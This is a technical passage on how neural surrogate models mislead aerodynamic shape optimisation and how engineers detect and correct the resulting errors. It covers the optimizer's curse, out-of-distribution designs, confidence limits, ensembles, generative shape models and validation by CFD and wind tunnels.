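In a 2006 paper on decision analysis, Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse. Someone who chooses the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased. The effect grows slowly with the number of candidates. In this example, 100 candidates would give an apparent gain of 5.0%, and a million would give 9.7%.

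Candidates in a real search also differ in their true drag, which makes the problem milder. Suppose the true values are normally distributed around 0.250 with standard deviation τ, and the errors have standard deviation σ. The expected true Cd of a shape with prediction p is then

0.250 + (p − 0.250) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With σ = 0.005 and 10,000 candidates, this gives the following results.

| Spread of true Cd (τ) | Lowest prediction | Expected true Cd of that shape |
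|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.231 | 0.250 |
| 0.0025 | 0.228 | 0.246 |
| 0.005 | 0.223 | 0.236 |
| 0.01 | 0.207 | 0.216 |

Four-fifths of the predicted gain is real in the last row, but only one-fifth is real in the second row, although the predicted values in the first two rows are almost the same. A search may therefore be more misleading towards its end, when the remaining candidates have nearly equal drag but the predictor's errors are as large as before.

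Smith and Winkler recommended correcting the best estimates by pulling them back towards the average. To apply the formula, a designer needs σ for the shapes the search has reached, and the test set may not give the right value.

The assumption of independent errors is also unrealistic. A network usually makes similar errors for similar shapes, so 10,000 variations on a few designs may behave more like a few hundred independent candidates, which would reduce the effect. Occasional very large errors would increase it. A gradient search moves towards lower predictions instead of sampling at random, so it can reach a large error that random sampling would almost never find.

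### Following the error out of the training data

Let J(x) be the true drag of a shape x and e(x) the surrogate's error, so that the predicted drag is J(x) + e(x). The search follows the slope of this sum:

∇J(x) + ∇e(x)

The true drag usually has a steep slope far from the best shape, and this outweighs the slope of the predictor's error. Near the best shape, the true slope is almost zero, so the slope of the error determines where the search goes next.

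For example, suppose the true drag coefficient is 0.250 + 0.01x², where x describes the shape, and the surrogate's error is −0.01x. True drag is lowest at x = 0, but predicted drag is lowest at x = 0.5, where the surrogate gives 0.2475 and the true value is 0.2525. A search that moves the shape from x = 0 to x = 0.5 therefore raises the true drag coefficient by 0.0025, while the predicted value falls by the same amount.

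Within the training data, the damage is small because the predictor's error changes gently and the true drag soon starts to rise. Outside the training data, nothing keeps the error small, and the optimizer can follow its slope further and further from that data.

Fazliani and colleagues saw this happen with a blended wing body, an aircraft whose fuselage and wings merge into one lifting shape. Their surrogate, BlendedNet, was trained on 8,830 simulations of 999 such aircraft. They used it to minimise total drag at five fixed lift coefficients, which averaged 0.206. Every search method produced a stubby aircraft with an aspect ratio of about 1.02 and a predicted drag coefficient of 0.003 to 0.004. The reference design had a drag coefficient of 0.027.

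NASA's formula for induced drag is enough to reject this result. With the most favourable efficiency factor for an ordinary flat wing, e = 1, the induced drag coefficient alone would be about

0.206² / (π × 1.02) = 0.013

That is more than three times the predicted total.

Fazliani and colleagues then required an aspect ratio of at least 2.5. The predicted drag rose to between 0.006 and 0.007, which is still implausible because induced drag would account for about 0.0054 at that aspect ratio, leaving almost nothing for friction and pressure drag. The search had moved to another corner of the design space, and the researchers concluded that changing the objective only changes which corner the search exploits.

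Each shape parameter was limited to its range in the training data, so the problem was the combination of values. In the first run, at least five of the ten parameters ended at their limits. If 999 training aircraft are spread evenly through the design space, the expected number with five of those parameters all in the tenth of their range nearest those limits is 999 × 0.1⁵, or about 0.01. Checking that each parameter is within its training range therefore gives little protection.

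Researchers in machine learning compare such shapes to adversarial examples, images that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In *Compositional Generative Inverse Design* (2024), Wu, Maruyama and colleagues report that searches through learned models of physical systems tend to fall into "adversarial modes". An ordinary search for low drag can produce such shapes without any intent to deceive, because it uses the network's gradients in much the same way as someone constructing an adversarial image.

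### A glider wing with crossed surfaces

Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, measured what happens when a search can leave the region where its surrogate model is reliable. They designed a small glider's wing and elevator movements together. For each airfoil, their software computes the best way to fly a task, then uses the result to improve the 18 numbers that describe the airfoil. The surrogate, NeuralFoil, predicts the wing's lift, drag and pitching moment.

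One task was to land softly in the shortest distance. The search minimised a function of the glider's position, sink rate and pitch at touchdown. Drag is useful in this task, and the search favoured thick airfoils that work as air brakes.

NeuralFoil returns a confidence value between 0 and 1 with each prediction. According to its published code, one of the network's outputs, z, estimates whether XFoil would converge for that airfoil and flight condition. The code then subtracts a penalty for being far from the training data:

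c = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z − d²/(2n))))

Here c is the confidence, n is the number of inputs and d is the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the training data, which measures distance relative to how much the data vary. For example, if the training airfoils had an average thickness of 12% and a standard deviation of 3%, a thickness of 21% would be three units away. The full calculation combines all the inputs and accounts for correlations between them. Far from the data, the d² term dominates and c falls towards zero.

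A glider passes through many angles of attack and speeds during one landing. Requiring high confidence at every possible condition would reject good airfoils because of conditions that the glider never meets, but a fixed list of conditions might miss some that it does. Affinita and colleagues therefore made the requirement follow the flight:

1. For the current airfoil, the software runs NeuralFoil on a grid of 1,024 combinations of angle of attack and Reynolds number.
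2. It fits a polynomial to the results and uses that to calculate the best trajectory from each of four launch heights.
3. It marks the grid points close to the conditions that the glider meets on those trajectories.
4. It adjusts the airfoil to lower the cost while keeping the confidence at the marked points at 0.6 or more.
5. The new airfoil flies differently, so the software calculates new trajectories and marks the points again.

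This adds almost no computing time, because the software already needs NeuralFoil's results at those points.

The researchers also ran the landing task without the confidence constraint. The predicted objective was 17% lower, at 160 instead of 192, and the confidence fell almost to zero. The airfoil's thickness was 33% of its chord, and its upper and lower surfaces crossed, even though the study's general formulation includes a minimum thickness. XFoil failed to converge at 92% of the conditions near the flight path, and NeuralFoil's median error at the others was 13%. With the constraint, the average confidence was 0.97 and the median error was 3.5%.

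An airfoil with crossed surfaces can't exist, so the predicted landing objective of 160 has no true value to compare it with. For the constrained design, the 3.5% describes agreement with XFoil on the landing task only, and Adler and colleagues found that XFoil's predictions for thick airfoils can be wrong.

### Two airfoil tasks with different errors

Surrogates don't always fail at the optimum. ShapeBench includes two airfoil tasks that use NeuralFoil, and Fazliani and colleagues checked the best designs from both tasks with XFoil.

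The first task maximises the lift-to-drag ratio at an angle of attack of 5° and a Reynolds number of ten million. Its constraints limit thickness, edge angles, wiggliness and pitching moment, and keep the surrogate's confidence above 0.90. Without them, the predicted ratio rises to between 400 and 700 as the confidence falls towards zero. The airfoils become thin and highly curved and break the pitching-moment limit, so the failure comes from both the problem formulation and the surrogate.

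With the constraints in place, four search methods found airfoils with predicted ratios between 255 and 364. A gradient method then refined each airfoil, bringing all four of NeuralFoil's predictions to about 360. XFoil gave about 327 for the refined airfoils, roughly 9% lower. The refined airfoils were almost identical, so they don't provide four independent measurements of NeuralFoil's error.

The second task is Drela's six-point drag problem for *Daedalus*. The predicted drag of the four best airfoils was within 0.5% of XFoil's values, and XFoil ranked them in the same order. Across the best designs from all five methods, the largest error was 2.67%.

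Selecting the candidate with the most favorable random error can't easily explain the 9% gap. Fazliani and colleagues quote an average drag error of 0.37% for NeuralFoil when the flow stays attached. If the errors were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 0.46%, and the most favorable error among 10,000 candidates would be about 1.8%. Doubling this to allow for errors in lift gives about 3.6%, still well short of 9%. NeuralFoil's errors must have been larger than average in the region where the search ended.

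Fazliani and colleagues give two reasons for the larger gap. The first is that the airfoil lies near the edge of the region where NeuralFoil is confident, where its predictions are least reliable. The second is that dividing lift by drag can combine two errors. If the surrogate overestimates lift by 3% and underestimates drag by 3%, the ratio is too high by

1.03 / 0.97 − 1 = 6.2%

Each airfoil in the six-point task must produce specified amounts of lift, so an overestimate of lift can't raise the score directly. But it can still lead the software to the wrong angle of attack, and therefore the wrong drag.

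Averaging drag over six conditions probably helps too. If the six errors were independent and equally large, the standard deviation of their average under Drela's weights would be 42% of that of a single error. The errors are probably correlated because all six belong to the same airfoil, so the benefit would be smaller. But underestimating a shape's drag at one lift coefficient lowers its average drag only a little unless the surrogate also underestimates its drag at the others.

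The tasks also differ in Reynolds number and in the shapes they favour, so the comparison can't show how much each cause contributes. Rerunning the six-point task with lift-to-drag ratio as the objective would help separate the causes.

Surrogate errors also affected a constraint in the first task. NeuralFoil's pitching moments were wrong by 0.003 to 0.005 near the limit of −0.133, so the researchers used a stricter limit of −0.125 during the refinement to make sure the airfoil would still meet the original limit in XFoil.

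### An unfamiliar sedan

Fan and colleagues tested their drag predictor on a sedan whose proportions and details differed from those of the sedan used in training. Before retraining, the network's average error on 15 versions of the new car was 14.88%, about 13 times its error on the kind of car it was trained on. It ranked 60% of pairs correctly by drag, compared with an average of 50% for random guessing.

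They also report a value of −18.42 for R², which compares the predictions with simply giving every car the average drag:

R² = 1 − Σ(Cᵢ − Ĉᵢ)² / Σ(Cᵢ − C̄)²

Here C̄ is the average CFD value. Perfect predictions give 1, and predicting the average for every car gives 0. A value of −18.42 means that the network's total squared error was 19.42 times that of predicting the average. The value is so low partly because the 15 cars were versions of one sedan with similar drag, which makes the denominator small. The error of almost 15% is easier to interpret.

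The software detected the problem before the search began. The first part of the network, the encoder, turns each car into a list of numbers, and the software compares the new car's list with those of the known cars. It measures the distance to the nearest known car, the average distance to the five nearest, and the cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists treated as vectors. The software sets each test's limit by treating each known car in turn as if it were new. A car that fails at least two of the three tests counts as out of distribution, and the new sedan failed all three.

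The researchers then simulated 150 versions of the new sedan and used 120 for retraining. Their predictor is a mixture of experts, which combines the predictions of several small networks using weights that depend on the car. They added another expert for the new sedan and kept the old training data. On the 15 test versions, the average error fell to 1.84% and R² rose to 0.9525.

During each search, a second check decides whether the best predicted shape needs a simulation. The software uses the encoder's numbers to calculate the shape's Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the training data, then finds the percentage of training cars that lie closer. If this is 60% or less, it accepts the shape. Otherwise it runs CFD. If the prediction is wrong by more than 2.5% or the drag hasn't improved, it simulates more shapes nearby, retrains the network and restarts the search. For their final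 results, the researchers ran CFD on every chosen shape, including those the software had accepted without it.

| Car | Starting Cd (CFD) | Predicted Cd of chosen shape | CFD value | Reduction by CFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People carrier | 0.3213 | 0.2905 | 0.2875 | 10.5% |
| SUV, before retraining | 0.3645 | 0.3389 | 0.3486 | 4.4% |
| SUV, after retraining | 0.3645 | 0.3397 | 0.3355 | 8.0% |
| Familiar sedan | 0.3096 | 0.2966 | 0.2967 | 4.2% |
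| New sedan, after retraining | 0.2745 | 0.2599 | 0.2541 | 7.4% |

In the first SUV search, the network overestimated the drag reduction, as expected. It predicted 7.0%, but CFD confirmed only 4.4%, so more than a third of the predicted reduction was error. Retraining the network then led to both a better car and a more accurate prediction.

In three of the other rows, however, the network overestimated the drag of the chosen shape, and for the familiar sedan it was almost exactly right. The optimizer's curse is about averages, so a few such results don't contradict it, but they do suggest that a well-controlled search can keep the effect small. Fan and colleagues changed only five regions of each car, within fixed limits, and the training cars varied in the same ways. Their searches therefore had less opportunity to reach unfamiliar shapes than the search for a blended wing body did.

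The same CFD solver produced the training data and the final checks, so these results don't show how well the predictions would agree with wind tunnel measurements.

### What a confidence limit can miss

In the glider study, a confidence limit prevented an impossible wing with almost no penalty. But the ShapeBench airfoil had a 9% gap even though its task required confidence above 0.90. NeuralFoil's confidence value estimates whether XFoil would converge and how familiar the inputs are. It does not directly estimate the error in drag, let alone in the lift-to-drag ratio.

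Designers also have to choose the confidence limit. Affinita and colleagues used 0.6, and Fazliani and colleagues used 0.90 with the same surrogate. A high limit may exclude an unusual shape that is better. Because the confidence also comes from a learned model, a search may find shapes for which that model gives too high a confidence.

If the confidence limit is enforced through a penalty, a search can accept lower confidence in exchange for better predicted performance. In ShapeBench's single-point task, violating a constraint completely lowers the score by 500 points of lift-to-drag ratio, and smaller violations lower it proportionally less. If the software measures the violation as (0.90 − c)/0.90, where c is the confidence, a confidence of 0.85 lowers the score by about 28 points. An airfoil with that confidence and a predicted ratio of 390 would then beat one that meets the limit and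 has a predicted ratio of 360.

A check that measures distance from a single centre can miss unfamiliar shapes when the training cars form several clusters. Fan and colleagues' second check works this way, although they found that their encoder separates the people carriers, SUVs and sedans into three clusters. Suppose that half the training cars have an encoder value near −1 and the other half near +1. The average is 0, so a shape at 0 would count as completely familiar even though no training car is near it. The risk was probably low in their searches, which stayed close to one starting car. A search that could gradually turn an SUV into a sedan would need to measure distance to the nearest known cars, as the first check does.

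Their evidence that the check works has a similar limitation. Large errors rarely coincided with low uncertainty on the test cars, but these cars were randomly deformed versions of familiar ones, and an optimiser might find the exceptions.

### Ensembles and error bars

For surrogates that don't provide a confidence value, Affinita and colleagues suggest measuring disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task, each from different random weights or on a different sample of the data. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer but may differ elsewhere, so the search can penalize shapes in proportion to the spread of the predictions.

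Averaging the predictions also reduces the selection effect, but only for errors that the networks don't share. Let s be the standard deviation of the shared error and r that of each network's separate error. The average of m networks has an error with standard deviation

√(s² + r²/m)

If the standard deviation is s = 0.004 for the error all networks share and r = 0.003 for each network's independent error, a single network's total error has the standard deviation of 0.005 used earlier. Averaging five networks reduces this only to 0.0042. The best of 10,000 candidates with the same true drag would still have a predicted Cd of 0.234, a false gain of 6.5% instead of 7.7%.

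Disagreement between the five networks in an ensemble depends on the errors that differ between them and does not measure the errors they share. If none of the training shapes has separated flow, all five may predict low drag for a shape where the flow would separate. They would agree closely, so the ensemble would assign high confidence to a bad prediction. Using different kinds of network may help, but their training data would still have the same gap.

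Affinita and colleagues also mention conformal prediction, which uses a predictor's errors on held-out cars to put a range around each prediction. A range wide enough to contain the true drag of 90% of the held-out cars should also contain it for about 90% of new cars drawn in the same way. But a search chooses cars for their low predictions, so the range could contain the true drag of far fewer than 90% of the shapes it selects.

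### Retraining on new simulations

Running a new simulation of the chosen shape measures the predictor's error, at least relative to the solver, instead of estimating it. Renganathan, Maulik and Ahuja (2020), in *Enhanced Data Efficiency Using Deep Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes*, included this step in a search for low-drag versions of the RAE-2822 airfoil, with eight shape variables. They first trained a neural network on a small set of simulations, then added a Gaussian process, a statistical model that fits the differences between the network's predictions and the simulated values and estimates its own uncertainty between the simulated shapes.

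The combined model matches every simulated result exactly. If the network underestimates the drag of a shape and the search chooses that shape, the new simulation corrects the prediction there and changes it for similar shapes, so the search has to look elsewhere. Renganathan and colleagues report that the combined model gave better results than the network alone for the same amount of computing, and that it needed only a few dozen simulations.

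A design problem with eight variables is small, and Renganathan and colleagues warn that learned models get harder to fit as the number of variables grows. With hundreds of variables, there are many more places where the model can predict falsely low drag, and each simulation corrects the model only in a small region. The search could use up its simulations checking one falsely low prediction after another.

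A new type of vehicle may also need many simulations before the search can start. Fan and colleagues ran 150 for one sedan. A search by simulation alone could need far more, and the retrained network can be reused in other searches on the same sedan.

The check that triggers retraining can also fail. If the software accepts a shape as familiar, it runs no simulation during the search, and a large error goes unnoticed unless someone simulates the final design. Simulating every chosen shape, as Fan and colleagues did for their published results, catches such errors and requires one simulation per search.

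Retraining also needs a solver that can analyse the suspicious shape. XFoil returned no results for the glider's crossed airfoil at most of the conditions that mattered. The published data for ShapeBench's passenger-car task came without a solver that could evaluate new shapes, so Fazliani and colleagues couldn't use one to check the cars that their searches produced.

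## Shape generators that drift away from real vehicles

In most of the searches described so far, engineers chose the design variables, such as the heights of waves along an airfoil or the movement of five regions of a car. A generative model learns its own variables from existing shapes. This lets a search change details that would be tedious to describe by hand, but it can also produce shapes that nobody would recognise as a vehicle.

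### From a list of numbers to a shape

A generative model represents each shape by a list of numbers called its latent vector. The latent space contains every possible list, and a neural network called the decoder turns any list into a shape.

*Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (Seiler, Talabot and colleagues, 2026) uses decoders that take a latent vector and a position in space. Each decoder returns the distance from that position to the shape's surface, negative if the position is inside the shape. Software repeats this over a grid of positions and draws the surface where the distance is zero.

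During training, the decoder learns to reproduce each example from that example's latent vector. The individual numbers in the vector usually have no simple meaning, such as the height of the roof. Given a vector unlike those of the training examples, the decoder still returns a shape, but its training doesn't ensure that the shape is a car.

Usable vectors make up a tiny part of the space. Suppose each number has to stay within 90% of its range for the shape to be usable. DeepSDF, an older model, describes a shape with 256 numbers, so the usable share would be 0.9²⁵⁶, or about two parts in a trillion. Seiler and colleagues' version of a newer model, 3DShape2VecSet, uses 2,048 numbers, which would reduce the share to about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁴. The large commercial-scale model Hunyuan3D uses 262,144. Real usable regions aren't simple boxes, and researchers usually picture them as a thin curved sheet,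 or manifold, inside the larger space. But the share shrinks in a similar way as models use more numbers.

### How a gradient step leaves the usable region

A gradient search updates the latent vector z by

z_new = z − η∇O(D(z))

where D is the decoder, O the objective, ∇ the slope with respect to the numbers in z, and η the step size. The formula contains nothing about whether the new vector is still usable.

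Suppose a latent space has two coordinates, z₁ and z₂, and every real car has z₂ = 0. Near the starting car, the predicted drag coefficient is 0.30 − 0.01z₁ − 0.03z₂. A gradient-descent step with η = 1 adds 0.01 to z₁ and 0.03 to z₂, so the search moves three times as far in z₂, away from the real cars, as it does in z₁. In a space with thousands of coordinates, most directions lead away from the usable vectors. Seiler and colleagues call movement away from these vectors manifold drift.

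### Making a chair smaller

Their simplest test involves no aerodynamics. The search starts from a chair and minimises its volume, which the software estimates from the decoder's signed distances f on a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 points:

V(z) = average of 1 / (1 + e^(100 f))

Each term is close to 1 inside the chair and close to 0 outside, so the average is the fraction of the grid that the chair fills. The software measures the decoded shape directly, without a surrogate that could mispredict the volume. But the objective rewards removing the legs as well as thinning them, because both reduce the volume.

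Seiler and colleagues trained their models on 2,419 chairs from ShapeNet, a public collection of 3D models, and optimised 100 others. When the volume had fallen by 70%, many of the chairs optimised with existing methods had lost legs or contained floating parts, especially with the larger decoder.

To measure the damage, the researchers compared the optimised chairs with unmodified ones. An image-recognition network converted pictures of each chair into a list of features, and the Fréchet distance compared the two groups:

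‖μᵣ − μₒ‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σₒ − 2(ΣᵣΣₒ)^½)

μ is a group's average feature list and Σ is its covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. The subscripts r and o mark the reference and optimised chairs, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower values mean the groups look more alike.

A plain gradient search scored 47 with DeepSDF and 88 with 3DShape2VecSet. The newer decoder can represent finer detail, but the search did more damage with it, despite a penalty for moving far from the starting vector.

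### Alternating between improvement and repair

Their remedy uses flow matching, a way of training a network to turn random noise into realistic latent vectors. During training, the software mixes noise x₀ with the vector x₁ of a real example:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁

The network takes the mixture as input and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the example. After training, generation starts from pure noise at t = 0 and follows the network's predictions in small steps until t = 1, where the result should be a plausible new vector.

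The optimiser uses only the last part of this path. For cars, each round works as follows:

1. The software takes 20 gradient steps to lower the predicted drag.
2. It mixes the resulting vector with noise, in the proportion 80% to 20%.
3. The flow network removes the noise in 20 steps, which pulls the vector back towards those of known cars.

The repair could also undo the drag reduction. To limit this, the flow network receives the drag value reached in step 1 and steers towards vectors with a similar value. In the chair test, which used volume instead of drag, every chair reached the 70% target within 1,000 rounds, whereas 30% failed to do so without the steering.

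This method lowered the Fréchet distance for chairs from 88 to 32 with the larger decoder. It helped little with DeepSDF, where the existing method D-Flow scored better (36 against 41).

### Cars with less drag and no wheels

For the drag test, Seiler and colleagues trained the generator on 836 ShapeNet cars and optimised 100 others. Their surrogate, a neural network, predicted the air pressure over each car's surface, and the software estimated drag by adding up the backward part of the pressure force, ignoring friction.

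They compared their method with five others: the plain gradient search, D-Flow, flow-matching guidance, ICTM and SGO. D-Flow adjusts the noise from which the flow network starts. Flow-matching guidance adds noise to the starting car's vector and steers the repair towards low drag, without separate gradient steps. ICTM adds a term to this guidance that favours probable vectors. SGO takes gradient steps with a penalty on improbable vectors.

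The other methods smoothed away details, damaged surfaces and removed wheels. At a predicted drag reduction of 30%, the plain gradient search had a Fréchet distance of 106, compared with 89 for the new method. SGO had almost matched the new method on chairs, but its distance on cars was 108, so the penalty that worked for the simpler chair objective was too weak for drag.

The new method slows the drift away from real vehicles but does not stop it. At a 10% drag reduction, it scored 62 and plain gradient search scored 85, where a higher score means the cars look less like real ones. At a 30% reduction, the new method scored 89, which is worse than plain gradient search at 10%.

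The researchers then ran CFD simulations on 20 cars per method, all with a predicted reduction of 30%. The table gives the results for four methods.

| Method | Average drag reduction in CFD | Average error of predicted Cd |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-matching guidance | 20.6% | 0.052 |
| ICTM | 21.0% | 0.049 |
| SGO | 19.3% | 0.045 |
| Gradient steps with flow repair | 17.4% | 0.041 |

All four fell well short of the prediction. Seiler and colleagues blame the surrogate's general inaccuracy and the missing friction. They also suggest that their method had the smallest error because its cars stayed closer to the training data. But that method also had the largest average shortfall, which is possible if the other methods' errors were larger but partly cancelled each other out.

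In the simulations, the three competing methods did reduce drag more. But some of their cars had become smooth blobs or had wheels merged into the body, and a featureless shape disturbs the air less than a car does. The main fault for these shapes was in the objective, which gave no value to wheels.

The simulation also failed for some badly distorted cars, usually because the software couldn't build a mesh around them. If the averages omit these cars, they cover only the less distorted ones.

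### Changing the encoder

In *TripOptimizer*, Vatani, Elrefaie and colleagues (2025) keep designs near known cars in a different way. Their model's encoder converts 50,000 points on a car's surface into a latent vector, and its decoder rebuilds the car from that vector. Another part of the network predicts drag from the same vector. They trained the whole model on DrivAerNet++, a collection of 8,000 simulated cars made by deforming versions of a standard research car.

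Instead of moving the latent vector directly, the software keeps the starting car's points fixed and adjusts the last three layers of the encoder. It minimises

(predicted Cd − target Cd)²

over 100 small steps. The altered encoder then gives the same points a new latent vector, which the unchanged decoder turns into a new car. Vatani and colleagues expect this to preserve more of the original design than a direct search, but they leave that comparison to future work. Nothing in the formula prevents the encoder from producing an unusable vector.

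Setting a drag target probably helps keep the shapes realistic, because further changes to the car don't improve the score once the predicted drag reaches the target. A search for the lowest possible drag would keep changing the car. The researchers chose a modest reduction of about 10%.

They checked two cars with CFD, on meshes of more than 150 million cells. A fastback's drag coefficient fell by 11.1%, from 0.280 to 0.249, although the paper gives the reduction as 11.8%. An estate car's fell by 9.6%, from 0.261 to 0.236. Both reductions were slightly larger than the model had predicted. These are the most detailed simulations of any generated car discussed here, but two cars are too few to show how often the method fails.

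### Changing the starting noise

Yang, Liem and colleagues (2025), in *Dflow-SUR*, apply D-Flow to airfoils and wings, with a surrogate to predict performance. If x₀ is the starting noise and x₁ the finished shape, the software calculates how the surrogate's score depends on x₁, then traces this back through every step of the flow:

∇ₓ₀L = (∂x₁/∂x₀)ᵀ ∇ₓ₁L

where L is the squared difference between predicted and desired performance. The search changes only x₀, so every candidate passes through the complete flow before the surrogate evaluates it. Yang and colleagues cite a mathematical result that, under certain assumptions, the flow suppresses changes in directions in which the training shapes don't vary. They conclude that the search stays on the manifold.

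In the airfoil test, 200 designs had to reach a lift coefficient of 0.7. The squared error was about 10,000 times smaller than with the best competing method, and the calculation took 74% less time. However, the error was calculated only against NeuralFoil, the surrogate that guided the search.

For wings, the average lift-to-drag ratio was 21.2, which is 15% higher than the 18.4 for designs sampled evenly around a standard wing, although the paper gives the increase as 11.8%. The CFD check consists of pressure maps for two wings, in which pressure varies more smoothly for the new method. Yang and colleagues treat differences between the surrogate and CFD as outside their study's scope.

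Seiler's car test casts doubt on the claim that D-Flow prevents drift. D-Flow's Fréchet distance was better than the plain gradient search's at a 10% drag reduction (72 versus 85), but at 30% it was 109, slightly worse than the gradient search. D-Flow also had the largest surrogate error of the six methods, 0.061, and took about 17 minutes per car, compared with about three for the flow repair.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Yang's airfoils have 16 shape parameters, while Seiler's cars have 2,048 latent numbers. A long search can also move the starting noise to values that random sampling would almost never produce, and the flow network has had little training on those values.

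### Generating examples before the search

*Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (Wei, Dufour and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator mainly to supply candidates and training data. Its model, DiffGeo, designs airfoils and compressor blades, not cars. DiffGeo uses diffusion, a relative of flow matching that removes noise over 1,000 small steps, and can adjust the latent vector at each step to satisfy geometric conditions.

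In one experiment, DiffGeo learned from 50 airfoils and generated 500 new ones with a limit on thickness. The researchers simulated these and used the results to train a surrogate for lift and drag. A gradient search with that surrogate produced an airfoil with a predicted lift-to-drag ratio of 8.26 and a simulated ratio of 7.72. The simulated ratio was 5.84 when they trained the surrogate on the original 50 airfoils instead, and 6.94 when they trained it on 500 random variations of the starting airfoil, within limits tuned by an expert.

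The simulations ignored friction, and the thickness limit was a maximum, so it didn't reserve room for a structure. Wei and colleagues present the airfoils as a test of the workflow, not as finished designs.

For compressor blades, the researchers specified the twist from root to tip. Of 300 generated blades, 26% had malformed surfaces because the guidance had pushed the latent vector too far. A generator can therefore drift even without a separate gradient search. CFD on a coarse mesh of 40,000 cells identified 45 blades with the required pressure ratio. Their median efficiency was 90.7%, compared with 89.3% for the ten suitable blades in the training data, a gain the researchers call indicative.

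### Can a generator find a new kind of shape?

A generator that stays close to existing vehicles may miss a better design that looks different. Suppose all the training cars have exposed wheels. A design with covered rear wheels might have less drag and still be practical, but the flow repair would tend to uncover the wheels, and the covers would raise the Fréchet distance just as damage would.

In Seiler's method, the amount of noise controls how strictly the repair holds a search to known shapes. With almost no noise, the repair changes little and the drift continues. With almost pure noise, the optimised car is erased and the flow network generates another one. No noise level lets the repair distinguish a useful invention from a malformed car if both are equally unlike the training data.

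DiffGeo's blades offer some evidence that a generator can go beyond its examples. All 75 training blades were blends of the same six designs. Wei and colleagues measured how far each generated blade was from the closest possible blend of those designs. The average distance was about 12% of the blade's width at the root, or 31% with guidance on thickness. The team interprets these distances as a sign of novelty.

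A malformed blade would also be far from every blend, so distance alone doesn't show that a blade is good. The efficiency calculations are better evidence, because the blades in that test were outside the range of blends and apparently slightly more efficient. They were still recognisable compressor blades. Wei and colleagues accept that the training data limit what DiffGeo can explore, and consider it suited to varying known designs, not to inventing new topologies (ways of connecting a shape's parts).

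This limitation matters little to a company that wants 10% less drag from next year's estate car. A team looking for an unfamiliar type of vehicle would need more varied training examples, or design variables that don't come from past vehicles.

A design can also look like a real car and still be infeasible. In one of Vatani's tests, lowering a fastback's roof by 8 centimetres reduced its drag by 3% in both the model and CFD. The result still looks like an ordinary car, but the passengers may no longer fit. The generator learns from outer surfaces, which don't show how much space the seats, engine or crash structure need, so engineers still have to write those requirements as constraints.

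## Checking a design before it is built

When a search ends, the winning shape's score comes from the same software that selected that shape. Engineers can check the score and the shape in several ways before anyone builds it.

| Check | Failures it can reveal | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the surrogate's training solver on the shape | Surrogate errors | Errors in that solver |
| Run a different solver or a finer mesh | Errors from the mesh or simplified equations | Errors that both simulations share |
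| Simulate other speeds, angles and loads | Tuning to the optimised conditions | Trouble at conditions nobody tried |
| Test in a wind tunnel or on a road | Wrong drag from any simulation | Missing requirements, such as cabin space |
| Have engineers review the shape | Missing requirements and impossible shapes | Small bumps, and wrong drag for a plausible shape |

### A second simulation

A second simulation is most useful when it differs from the first. Fan and colleagues checked their cars and Fazliani and colleagues checked their airfoils, each using the solver that had produced their surrogate's training data. Such checks measure the surrogate's error but repeat any error in the solver.

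Several solvers can all give the same misleading answer, as they did for the McGill airfoil, which has two possible flows. Restarting the calculation from a different initial flow is one way to look for a second solution.

The second solver should also analyse the original shape. Suppose the first solver gives a drag coefficient of 0.250 for the original and 0.232 for the new design, while the second gives 0.262 and 0.249. Their results for the original differ by 5%, but both show an improvement, of 7% and 5% respectively. Someone who ran only the new design through the second solver would compare 0.249 with 0.250 and conclude that the search had barely reduced drag.

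A simulation also gives forces that the objective left out. *Multi-Objective Aerodynamic Optimization of Ride Height and Rake Angle* (2025) used learned models to choose how high a sedan sits and how far it tilts, then simulated the chosen settings. At the setting for minimum drag, the models' predictions were off by 2.5% for drag and 9.2% for lift. The simulation gave a drag coefficient of 0.278 and a lift coefficient of 0.013, which means the car produced slight lift instead of downforce. The lift is only about 15 newtons for a car with a frontal area of 2.2 square metres at 108 km/h, so it would hardly matter. More lift could reduce the tyres' grip, and an engineer who read only the drag figure would miss it.

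A more accurate solver won't make up for a requirement missing from the objective. *Geometry-Aware Neural Optimizer for Shape Optimization and Inversion* (2026) describes a competing optimiser, PhysGen, that often reduced a car's drag by shrinking the side mirrors or sweeping them back. CFD would probably confirm part of the saving, because smaller mirrors disturb the air less, but it wouldn't show whether the driver could still see enough behind the car.

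The paper's own optimiser can protect parts by removing the component of each step that would move them, but someone must first decide which parts need protection. With the mirrors chosen, it largely preserved them, and simulations with OpenFOAM, an open-source CFD program, gave drag reductions of 6.6% for an estate car and 7.0% for a fastback.

### Other conditions and imperfect copies

Mapping an aircraft's performance away from its design point, as Kenway and Martins did, takes hundreds of simulations. A smaller check is to simulate conditions halfway between the optimised ones, where Drela's six-point airfoil lost most of its advantage. A handful of these runs can show that a design is tuned too closely to the optimised conditions, but they won't reveal a problem outside the sampled range, such as flow separation at landing speed.

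The finished object will also differ slightly from the computer model. Li and colleagues note that most CFD-based optimisation ignores manufacturing errors and wear, which can cause an unexpected loss of performance. If x is the optimised shape and δ a small random building error, the drag is approximately

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + ½ δᵀHδ

where H contains the second derivatives of drag with respect to the design variables. There is no first-order term because the slope is zero at an optimum, provided that no constraint is holding the search back. Suppose an error of t millimetres in one variable adds 4t² counts. With a standard deviation of 0.5 millimetres, the average penalty is 4 × 0.5² = 1 count, and with 1 millimetre it is 4 counts. An engineer can estimate this penalty by adding random errors to the shape and simulating the results. If the penalty is larger than the improvement, the workshop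 needs tighter tolerances or the designer needs a less sensitive shape.

### Wind tunnels and roads

A physical test avoids the solver's errors. *From Wind Tunnels to an AI-Supported Data-Driven Development Ecosystem* (2026) says that, despite advances in CFD, wind-tunnel testing is indispensable for validation and for homologation, the official approval of a vehicle.

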